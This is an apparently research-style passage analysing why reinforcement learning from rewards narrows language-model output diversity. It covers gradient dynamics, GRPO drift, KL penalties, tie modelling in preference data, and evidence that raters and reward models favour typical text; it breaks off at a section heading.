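If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead.

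Suppose outcomes A and B are correct, with rewards of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of 0. The model initially gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.1 and B's at 0.06, so the log-ratio of A to B grows at 0.04.

That growth doesn't continue at the same rate, because the advantage that A and B share always equals the probability of C, which training drives towards zero. Solving the equations gives the following figures, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

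| Probability of C | Time, plain gradient | A : B, plain gradient | A : B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 63 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 570 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 5,300 | 28 | 1.7 |

In the long run, the ratio of A to B grows roughly with the square root of training time. Nothing limits this ratio, so A eventually dominates. But a developer who stops training when the model is 99% correct would still see both answers, with A 3.8 times as common as B.

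### Plain and natural gradients

The last column of the table uses the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities, instead of by how much it changes the logits. This removes the factor p_i, so each logit moves at the rate a_i. For any two outcomes,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = a_i − a_j = r_i − r_j.

The right-hand side is zero for a tie, so A and B stay at 5:3 throughout, while C still disappears. Both methods maximise the same expected reward, so the preference for the more common correct answer comes from the plain gradient.

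Sinha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their theorem supports. They argue that the log-ratio grows linearly, so the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable. In the example, exponential growth at the starting rate would make A about 13 billion times as common as B by time 570, but the actual ratio at that time is 9.5. Their abstract also says that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards. That is the natural-gradient rule, which makes the ratio grow exponentially when outcomes have unequal rewards but doesn't change it when they are tied. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and neither method changes anything.

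Without a penalty, unequal rewards lead to collapse under both methods. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a model that receives a reward of 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for writing "party". Training keeps raising the logit for "wedding", so the probability of "party" falls almost to zero even though its reward is half as large. Under the natural gradient, even a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by ten after 230 units of time. A KL penalty with weight β would stop this growth at exp(Δ/β) times the reference model's ratio, where Δ is the difference in reward.

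In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the plain gradient for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. They find that a correct answer's share of all correct answers, y_i, grows when it is above Σ y_j² and shrinks when it is below.

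The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers are the same. With shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 0.345. The first two shares are above that value and the third is below it, so the two most common answers gain at first and the third loses. As the shares become less even, the sum rises and the second answer begins to shrink too. Eventually only the answer with the largest starting share remains. Wrong answers become more evenly spread, because the model samples common mistakes more often and training therefore suppresses them faster.

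Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning when mistakes are rare, but it multiplies the change in every logit by the same factor. In the example with A, B and C, GRPO would therefore still reach a ratio of 3.8 when C falls to 1%, but sooner. At any accuracy, the narrowing among correct answers would be the same as in the table.

Language models complicate this comparison. They have no separate logit for each complete answer, and a change that makes one answer more likely also affects others. Their optimisers also rescale gradients, so the updates follow neither the plain gradient nor the natural one.

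### What a KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a penalty changes the objective. The gradient then treats each outcome as if its reward were

r_i − β log(p_i/π_ref,i),

and calculates advantages from these adjusted rewards. If A gains on B relative to the reference model, A's adjusted reward falls below B's. At the optimum the adjusted rewards are all equal, which restores the 5:3 ratio. The KL penalty therefore does change where a tie ends up.

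The penalty may take a long time to correct an imbalance. Near the optimum in this example, it needs about 2/β units of time to remove most of one. For β = 0.001 that is about 2,000 units, whereas the model without a penalty is 99% correct after 63. A run with this penalty that stops at 99% would therefore look almost the same as a run without one. This could help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed even though their penalised optimum was diverse.

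Sinha and colleagues also tested a tie directly, in a grid where a policy moves step by step to a destination. Two destinations had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but eventually ended up at the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus.

Some imbalance is expected here, for the same reason as with the two puns. A policy that used all 42 paths equally often would choose the destination with 35 of them 83% of the time. The plain gradient favors common outcomes, which could explain the further rise from 83% to nearly 100%. The proposed remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs.

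### Ties decided by chance

In some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, the model ended up always producing 2, although the base model favoured 1. The KL optimum and the plain gradient's average movement both keep the more common of two tied answers ahead, so neither predicts this result, but random sampling can cause it.

Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two correct answers, and a group contains eight correct answers. The chance of an even split is 27%. Otherwise, one answer receives more reinforcement by luck, and the model is already more likely to give that answer when it generates the next group. Without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, nothing corrects the imbalance. If an answer's probability falls so low that the model never samples it, training cannot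 reinforce it again.

In an extreme case, the model adopts the exact proportions of its last eight correct answers after each round. The chance that two of its answers differ then falls by an eighth per round on average, to 7% of its original value after twenty rounds. Each answer's chance of eventually being the only one left equals its starting share, so if two answers start at 5:3, the rarer one replaces the other in 37.5% of runs. Repeating a run with different seeds can therefore help to distinguish drift from a systematic push, which should favor the more common answer nearly every time.

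Actual updates are much smaller than this. Rad and colleagues calculate that the random fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of answers in a group, so quadrupling the group size halves the fluctuations.

Under GRPO, drift among correct answers also depends on the model making mistakes. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Drift therefore slows as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Under a method that reinforces each answer by its raw reward, without subtracting an average, the model would keep drifting even if it never made a mistake.

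### When a model can't represent the optimum

The discussion so far assumed that the model could assign any probabilities to its answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines what happens when it can't. With pass/fail rewards, the optimum under a KL penalty approaches the "filtered model" as β shrinks. The filtered model is ideal for anyone who wants accuracy without losing variety, because it removes all of the base model's wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions.

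A real model may be unable to produce that distribution, and with a small β, the objective then favors even a slight gain in accuracy over any amount of variety. Dymetman gives an example with three correct and two wrong answers, in which the base model is right half the time. One candidate model is 93% correct and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. Another is 98% correct but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Putting his figures into the KL objective shows that the second candidate scores higher when β is below about 0.064, which is within the usual range.

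He argues that a model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct answer, since it only has to make each next token nearly certain. To reproduce the filtered model, it must coordinate its choices at every branching point. For some simple checks, no model of this type can match the filtered distribution.

His demonstration uses strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible strings. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The model being trained is a bigram model, which generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it generates the last symbol without access to the first.

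| β | Most probable strings after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 strings |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The restriction explains much of this loss. A bigram model can always be correct only if the middle symbol determines both ends of the string, so such a model can produce at most three of the nine correct strings. For example, it can produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying each symbol from the one before.

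But the restriction doesn't explain the final step from three strings to one. A bigram model that kept all three in the base model's proportions would be just as accurate and closer to the base model, so it would score higher under the KL objective at every β. Gradient ascent must have failed to find it. Dymetman's check supports this reading, because a model without the restriction, which can represent the filtered distribution, also collapsed when β was small. He attributes that collapse to the strong early push towards accuracy.

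He presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. Modern language models can see all of the preceding text, so they don't share the bigram model's particular weakness. How far they fall short of the filtered model is an empirical question.

### Ties in the labels

Ties also cause problems earlier, when raters produce preference data, because most datasets require them to pick a winner. If two jokes each win half of the comparisons between them, the raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one joke and half the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives the jokes equal rewards in both cases.

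Liu and colleagues propose letting raters declare a tie and fitting a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a parameter θ, which is at least 1 and is larger when raters declare ties more readily:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + θ exp r(y₂)].

The chance of a tie is one minus the sum of each answer's chance of winning. For two answers with equal rewards, it is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Setting θ to 1 rules out ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model. With θ = 5, raters call two answers with equal rewards a tie two thirds of the time.

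Suppose such raters have to choose anyway, and toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model still estimates exact ties correctly, but it underestimates every real difference in reward. With θ = 5, it estimates a true difference of 1 as 0.58. Liu and colleagues prove that the error is at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], or 0.96 when θ = 5.

A simulation tested this with randomly generated true rewards. The Rao–Kupper model produced the labels, and a coin toss settled the ties for the Bradley–Terry version. Two copies of the same neural network learned rewards, one with each method. The Rao–Kupper network's average error in estimating reward differences was smaller by 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These improvements agree with the theory in direction but are small compared with the theoretical limits, and the simulated raters followed exactly the model that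 the Rao–Kupper method assumes.

The paper used two language models, rather than people, to judge whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2-72B labelled 3,553 (about 2%). These rates are hard to reconcile with the θ of 5 that worked best in the paper's training experiments. At that value, even a pair whose rewards differ by 1 would be a tie 58% of the time. The correction may help for some reason other than recovering hidden ties, or the two models may have labelled too few pairs as ties.

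The coin-toss assumption is crucial. Suppose instead that indifferent raters, when forced to choose, pick the more familiar answer 60% of the time. With θ = 5 and two equally good answers, the familiar one wins 57% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it an extra reward of 0.27. At β = 0.1, this makes the ratio of its probability to the other answer's 15 times what it was under the reference model. If the same raters could declare a tie, each answer would win a sixth of the comparisons, and the Rao–Kupper model would correctly give the two answers equal rewards.

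## Do human raters prefer typical answers?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α, the typicality weight, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chat replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. From the training data, they formed 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. If correctness captures everything that makes a reply useful, and raters have no typicality preference, a base model's log-probabilities shouldn't predict which reply in a pair has the higher helpfulness rating.

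### The HelpSteer regression

The log-probabilities did predict it. The regression was a Bradley–Terry model with a single predictor:

log [P(i rated higher) / P(j rated higher)] = α (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ),

where ℓ is a reply's average log-probability per token under a base model. Zhang and colleagues fitted it with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then repeated the exercise on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

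| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 28 points |
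| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 29 points |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that a reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher rating about 59% of the time. The 17-point gain is the rise from about 41%, for a reply one standard deviation less typical than its rival, to that 59%. The published figures imply that one standard deviation among the matched pairs is log(1.42)/0.57, or about 0.62. At that difference, the more typical reply's tokens are on average nearly twice as probable as its rival's. The preference is modest for any one pair, but with thousands of pairs it is very unlikely to be chance.

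In the larger sample, α is lower but the odds ratios are higher, because the odds ratio also depends on how much the replies differ in typicality. By the same calculation, the standard deviation in that sample is about 1.3. Replies with different correctness ratings must therefore differ much more in likelihood than replies with the same rating. This suggests some connection between likelihood and correctness, although a larger spread doesn't show its direction.

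A regression on winners also has to leave out pairs of replies with the same helpfulness rating, which exaggerates α if raters are often indifferent. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 5, dropping these ties multiplies the estimate of a small reward difference by 1.67, so an estimated α of 0.57 would correspond to a true weight of about 0.34. A reward model trained only on pairs with a winner would still learn the larger weight.

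### Other preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues then looked at four more datasets. Most of these have no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers used a simpler measure, the share of pairs in which a base model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and used five base models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer was likelier |
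|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

They summarise the rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but two of the TL;DR figures are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no preference. They also report that larger models generally have higher rates. That holds within the Gemma and Llama families, apart from one tie, but the highest rates on HelpSteer2 and Skywork both come from a small model, Qwen3-4B.

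GPT-4 chose the winners in UltraFeedback, so that dataset isn't evidence about people. Machine raters may also respond more strongly to predictable text than people do. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compares human and machine verdicts on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two anonymous chatbots. Every model's verdicts changed more with perplexity than the human votes did. Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 contain purely human choices, and the TL;DR result is the weakest of the four datasets.

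Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already made nearly the same measurement for a different purpose in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They wanted to know whether preference training teaches models to give preferred answers higher probabilities, so they also measured how often models did so before that training. They used 1,000 pairs per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The table shows the range across the seven models they list that had only been pretrained.

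| Dataset | Likelihood per token | Likelihood of whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| HH-RLHF, training set | 52.7–54.4% | 46.3–46.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation set | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |

The first three rows of per-token figures show a weak preference for the likelier answer, or none. For comparison, the HelpSteer coefficient of 0.57 implies a rate of about 57% if differences in log-probability follow a bell curve. Chen and colleagues used older models with at most seven billion parameters. This may explain some of the gap but can't easily explain all of it, since even Gemma-3-4B gave 57.8% on HelpSteer2.

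Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit replies, where one reply counts as preferred if it got more upvotes despite appearing later. Readers favoured the more predictable reply in the training set but the less predictable one in the test set. The difference of about 14 points is far too large to be sampling error. Whatever the cause, a typicality preference measured on one collection of text may not carry over to another, even one from the same website.

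Every value in the last column is below 50%. Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. This is a problem for a reward that includes α times the log-probability of the whole answer, because a positive α makes the reward favour short answers, whereas raters on the whole preferred longer ones.

### Quality and length

When raters choose likelier answers, likelihood may not be the reason, because good answers could be more predictable than bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' four-dataset check doesn't control for quality, so the argument that raters prefer typical answers depends entirely on the HelpSteer pairs.

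Matching those pairs on correctness helps, but two explanations of how to reset a router can be equally correct even if one rambles or leaves out the model number. HelpSteer rates correctness on a five-point scale, so replies with the same rating can still differ in correctness. The dataset also rates coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adding these ratings to the regression would be an easy way to test whether α stays positive.

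The hidden difference in quality wouldn't have to be large. Suppose raters have no preference for typical replies, but a reply that is one standard deviation more typical is also better by 0.35 in true utility. Raters would choose the better reply 59% of the time, and the regression would produce an α of about 0.57.

A link between typicality and human preference is plausible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reviews earlier work in which raising a model's sampling temperature increased incoherence more than novelty. Text that a model finds improbable may be original, but it may also contain mistakes or be incoherent. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) reports that larger per-token likelihood gaps between the two answers go with clearer preferences in UltraFeedback, so it uses the reference model to select good training pairs. This is weaker support than it sounds,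 because GPT-4 labelled the pairs and the selection rule uses the size of the gap regardless of which answer is likelier.

Length is a second possible confound. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty on long answers, but the average still depends on length. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that the perplexity of well-written Wikipedia sentences fell as they got longer, and varied wildly below 25 tokens. The opening words of a text are hard to predict, and they make up a larger share of the average in a short text. In an extreme case reported by Nik Khah and Bahreini, a model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token, more than three times the average for that model's stories. (A nat is the unit of surprise based on natural logarithms.) They corrected for this by showing the scoring model the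 writing prompt first.

Including the prompt doesn't remove the whole effect. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) scored worked solutions to mathematical problems, with the problem included as context. The first token of each reasoning step was hard to predict, since it often determines where the argument goes next, and it lowered the average more in short steps. In one example, an eight-token step beginning "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41. Choosing the solutions with the highest average therefore meant choosing those with long steps. The total length of a solution had a much weaker effect, so the size of the bias probably depends on how a text is organised.

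If longer replies look more typical and raters also prefer longer replies, a regression that omits length will attribute some of that preference to typicality. Zhang and colleagues' models include likelihood and correctness but not length. Length would be easy to add, but the result might be hard to interpret. In the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases, so no regression could separate the effects of length and quality. In a follow-up, 12 annotators judged 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. Even this didn't isolate a length bias, because rewriting an answer to a new length can change its quality, and a longer answer may contain more useful analysis.

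A large enough collection of votes can also help separate these influences. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes on French-language answers from 116 models. It estimates how formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure are each associated with winning, using a single statistical model that controls for which model wrote each answer. Adding a base model's log-probability for each answer to such a statistical model would show whether typicality predicts votes after accounting for the features that usually accompany it.

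### What the estimate implies for training

If the HelpSteer estimate is right and reflects a real preference, its effect on training depends on the length of the answers, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α per token. The table below is calculated from their coefficient of 0.57, using the corrected exponent γ = 1 + α/(βL) for answers of L tokens. They do not report these values themselves.

| β | γ for a one-token answer | γ for a 100-token answer |
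|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 6.7 |

At β = 0.1, a 100-token answer therefore has a γ of about 1.06, and 6.7 applies only to single-token answers. Answers that name a US state are nearly that short. But HelpSteer consists mainly of much longer replies, so applying its coefficient to one-word answers is an extrapolation.

The data rule out the larger figure for long replies. If two 100-token replies differ by one standard deviation in per-token log-probability (0.62), their whole-answer log-probabilities differ by 62. If α = 0.57 applied to that difference, the log-odds would be 35, and raters would choose the less typical reply about once in 10¹⁵ comparisons, but they chose it about 41% of the time.

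Even with γ near 1, the preference has a real effect. The same pair of replies differs in reward by 0.35, so at β = 0.1, training multiplies how common the typical reply is relative to the other by 33.

### Familiarity and novelty in psychology

The regression doesn't show why raters would like typical text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference to well-established findings in cognitive psychology, and several lines of research support this explanation. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, showed people unfamiliar words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some as many as 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to the items they had seen more often.

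One explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argue that people enjoy things more when they can process them easily. This would also account for the appeal of prototypes, the most central examples of a category. In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (2006), Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues had people categorise patterns of random dots and rate how attractive they were. People found patterns closer to the prototype easier to categorise and more attractive. Ease of processing explained much of the attraction, though some remained after the analysis controlled for it.

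Evidence from dot patterns applies only indirectly to chat replies. The mere-exposure effect concerns repeated encounters with the same item, whereas a rater normally sees a reply for the first time. A base model's log-probability measures how predictable the words are, which may correspond to ease of reading but isn't a measure of it. The psychological findings make a typicality preference plausible for text, but they don't establish how large it should be.

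There are also reasons to expect an opposing preference for novelty. In *Most Advanced, Yet Acceptable*, Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) asked people to rate consumer products for typicality, novelty and attractiveness. Neither typicality nor novelty alone correlated significantly with attractiveness. But people clearly preferred more typical designs when novelty was held fixed, and more novel designs when typicality was held fixed. The two preferences had hidden each other because typical products are seldom novel.

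Log-probability can't separate a preference for typicality from a preference for novelty, because one number represents both. Suppose raters reward typicality with weight α and novelty with weight ν, and that novelty falls by one unit whenever typicality rises by one. A regression on typicality alone would then estimate α − ν. An estimate of 0.57 could mean that α = 0.57 and ν = 0, or that α = 1.57 and ν = 1. The difference matters in practice if a response can be typical in one way and novel in another, like a joke with a fresh premise and plain wording. A reward model that learned only the net effect would not reward the fresh premise.

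Liking may also peak at moderate familiarity. Berlyne (1971), in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, proposed that people like moderately novel and complex things best, so that liking plotted against novelty forms an inverted U. Repeated exposure seems to produce a similar pattern. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, combined the results of many experiments and found that liking first rose with the number of exposures and later fell.

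The HelpSteer result is compatible with a preference that reverses for very predictable replies, because a straight line fitted to an inverted U has a positive slope if most of the data lie on the rising side. One way to check is to add the square of the log-probability to the regression. The shape of the preference matters because an optimiser moves a model away from the replies that people rated. A linear reward would keep rising as text became more predictable, whereas an inverted U would peak at a moderate level of predictability, where a trained model would settle and where there may be many replies.

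### The likelihood trap

Human ratings of generated text fall at high likelihoods. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write 30-token continuations of short passages. They chose 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, or −1.9 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

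In one of their examples, a passage reports that the Atlanta Falcons have started the season well under a new coach and breaks off as it turns to the quarterback. A continuation with a very low probability was gibberish. One with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable sports writing, though not quite grammatical where it joined the passage. A more probable one, at −14, repeated the passage's opening sentence almost word for word, which is easy to predict but makes for bad writing.

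Every text was 30 tokens long, so length can't explain the curve. But the experiment can't separate a taste for familiarity from a taste for quality, because quality changes along with likelihood. Ratings rise as the text goes from nonsense to sense, and fall as it becomes repetitive. A rater who cared only about quality could produce the whole curve. The trap is therefore better evidence that likelihood is an unreliable measure of quality than that people tire of typical writing.

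Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling were more probable than the peak, so nearly all of them were in the range where ratings rise with probability. People who compare ordinary samples will therefore usually prefer the more probable text. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn a linear relationship between probability and reward. Reinforcement learning could then push outputs past the peak, where there are hardly any ratings, and the developer would not be able to see the problem in the original data.

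GPT-2 is an old, small model with an unusually strong tendency to repeat itself, but there is some sign that the problem isn't confined to it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) built simple samplers that get excellent perplexity scores by producing artificially predictable text. Three of four AI judges ranked them below every properly trained model in the comparison. Human raters judged only the trained models and real text, so the study doesn't show where people would have ranked the samplers.

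### Differences between readers

Most of this evidence comes from assistant replies, summaries and short continuations. Stories are a more relevant test, because a story prompt has many equally good answers and models' stories lose much of their variety in post-training. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs, so a preference for predictable text should have counted against it.

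| Comparison | Average perplexity | Votes for the less predictable story | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning effort) and GPT-4o | 16.0 and 9.5 | 60.0% | 43–78% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) and GPT-4o | 16.7 and 9.5 | 62.9% | 46–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9 and 5.1 | 42.9% | 27–58% |

These gaps in perplexity correspond to differences of roughly 0.5 or 0.6 in average log-probability. With the HelpSteer coefficient and no difference in quality, the less predictable story should win about 42% of the votes. The result for the DeepSeek models, which share a base model, was almost exactly that, but with GPT-5 the preference went the other way. Both results are weak evidence because all three intervals include 50%, the models differ in more than predictability, and the perplexities come from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model.

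Readers' votes also depended on the question they were asked. They preferred DeepSeek-V3's more predictable stories overall, but when asked which story was more emotionally provoking, they chose DeepSeek-R1's 61% of the time. A developer who collects only overall preferences would miss this difference.

The readers disagreed widely with one another. One voted for the reasoning model's story 37% of the time and another 80%. In most of the statistical models the researchers fitted, differences between readers accounted for more variation than differences between story pairs. A single α averages over these readers, so a reward model trained on their combined votes could have a small positive typicality weight even though some of them consistently prefer the less predictable story.

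Training in literature might explain some of the disagreement, since people who read a lot will recognise a stock phrase sooner. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, found that non-expert readers rated AI poems higher than poems by well-known poets. They suggest this is because the AI poems were easier to understand, which is consistent with processing fluency.

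Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and lay readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Expert writers and AI models both wrote passages in the style of established authors. When the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers had mixed opinions. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the fine-tuned models losing recognisable AI habits, including a high density of clichés.

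That result fits the idea that experts penalise typical phrasing more than lay readers do, although the study measured clichés and other habits of style, not log-probability. But Hekkert and colleagues found that typicality and novelty had the same relative importance for people at all the levels of design expertise they compared.

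## Do reward models and AI judges prefer typical answers?

In RLHF, the optimiser has access only to the reward model's scores, so the typicality weight in those scores determines how far training sharpens the reference model. Suppose raters have a typicality weight of 0.1. A reward model trained on their choices could have a weight of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. With β at 0.1, γ would then be 1.5, 2 or 3, respectively.

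A reward model might add to the raters' preference for typical text because it usually starts as a pretrained language model, which encodes how common different kinds of text are. Developers also often replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers. If these judges prefer typical text, that preference enters the training data even with methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model.

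### Rewards for the style of particular models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They used 2,400 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected reply, from a dataset of replies by 24 models. For each of ten instruction-tuned language models, they calculated every reply's average log-probability per byte, s_m, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

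Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models.

A positive value means that model m predicts the reply unusually well. They then calculated the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward across all 4,800 replies. The table shows six of the ten language models. The column headings give each reward model's developer and the model it was built on.

| Language model m | AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
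|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

The average absolute correlation for each reward model was between 0.08 and 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance in reward ranks. The largest single correlation, 0.37, corresponds to 14%.

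These figures are weak evidence about typicality in general, because subtracting the median removes most of it. If a stock opening is equally predictable under all ten models, its Δs_m is zero for each. A reward model could therefore score stock openings much higher than other openings and still have correlations near zero throughout the table. Correlating the reward with the median itself would be a more direct test.

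The reward models also don't consistently favour the style of their own base models. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B has a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3 8B's style and 0.17 with Llama 3.1's. All five reward models favour text that fits Qwen2.5 7B's style, although none is built on it. The analysis doesn't control for quality, so they may be rewarding the style itself, or text in that style may be better.

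Pooling answers to different prompts is another weakness, because an optimiser compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues show that a published correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

### Leanings inherited from pretraining

There is stronger evidence that base models influence the reward models built on them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across 27 positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones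 did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever.

The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset. Reward models trained from Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

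This is the pattern that a typicality preference would produce. If each reward model's score contained α times its own base model's log-probability, two reward models trained on the same data would differ in their scores for an answer y by

α [log π_Llama(y | x) − log π_Gemma(y | x)].

But the result doesn't establish such a preference, because a reward model could inherit an association between "greatest" and "freedom" and rely on it when the preference data contain nothing relevant, without favouring probable words in general. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to check whether, among many equally good answers, a single reward model gives higher rewards to those with higher log-probabilities under its base model.

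An informal comparison in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that rewards at least differ from log-probabilities. "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the Gemma base models' most probable answers, but not among the answers that the study's reward models scored highest. Common function words such as "The" also ranked high in many of the log-probability lists.

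The preferences a reward model inherits from its base model affect diversity differently depending on which model it is used to train. If both models share a base, the inherited preferences favour answers that were already common, so they act like a preference for typical answers. If the bases differ, the inherited preferences can favour answers that the model in training rarely gave.

### AI judges and predictable text

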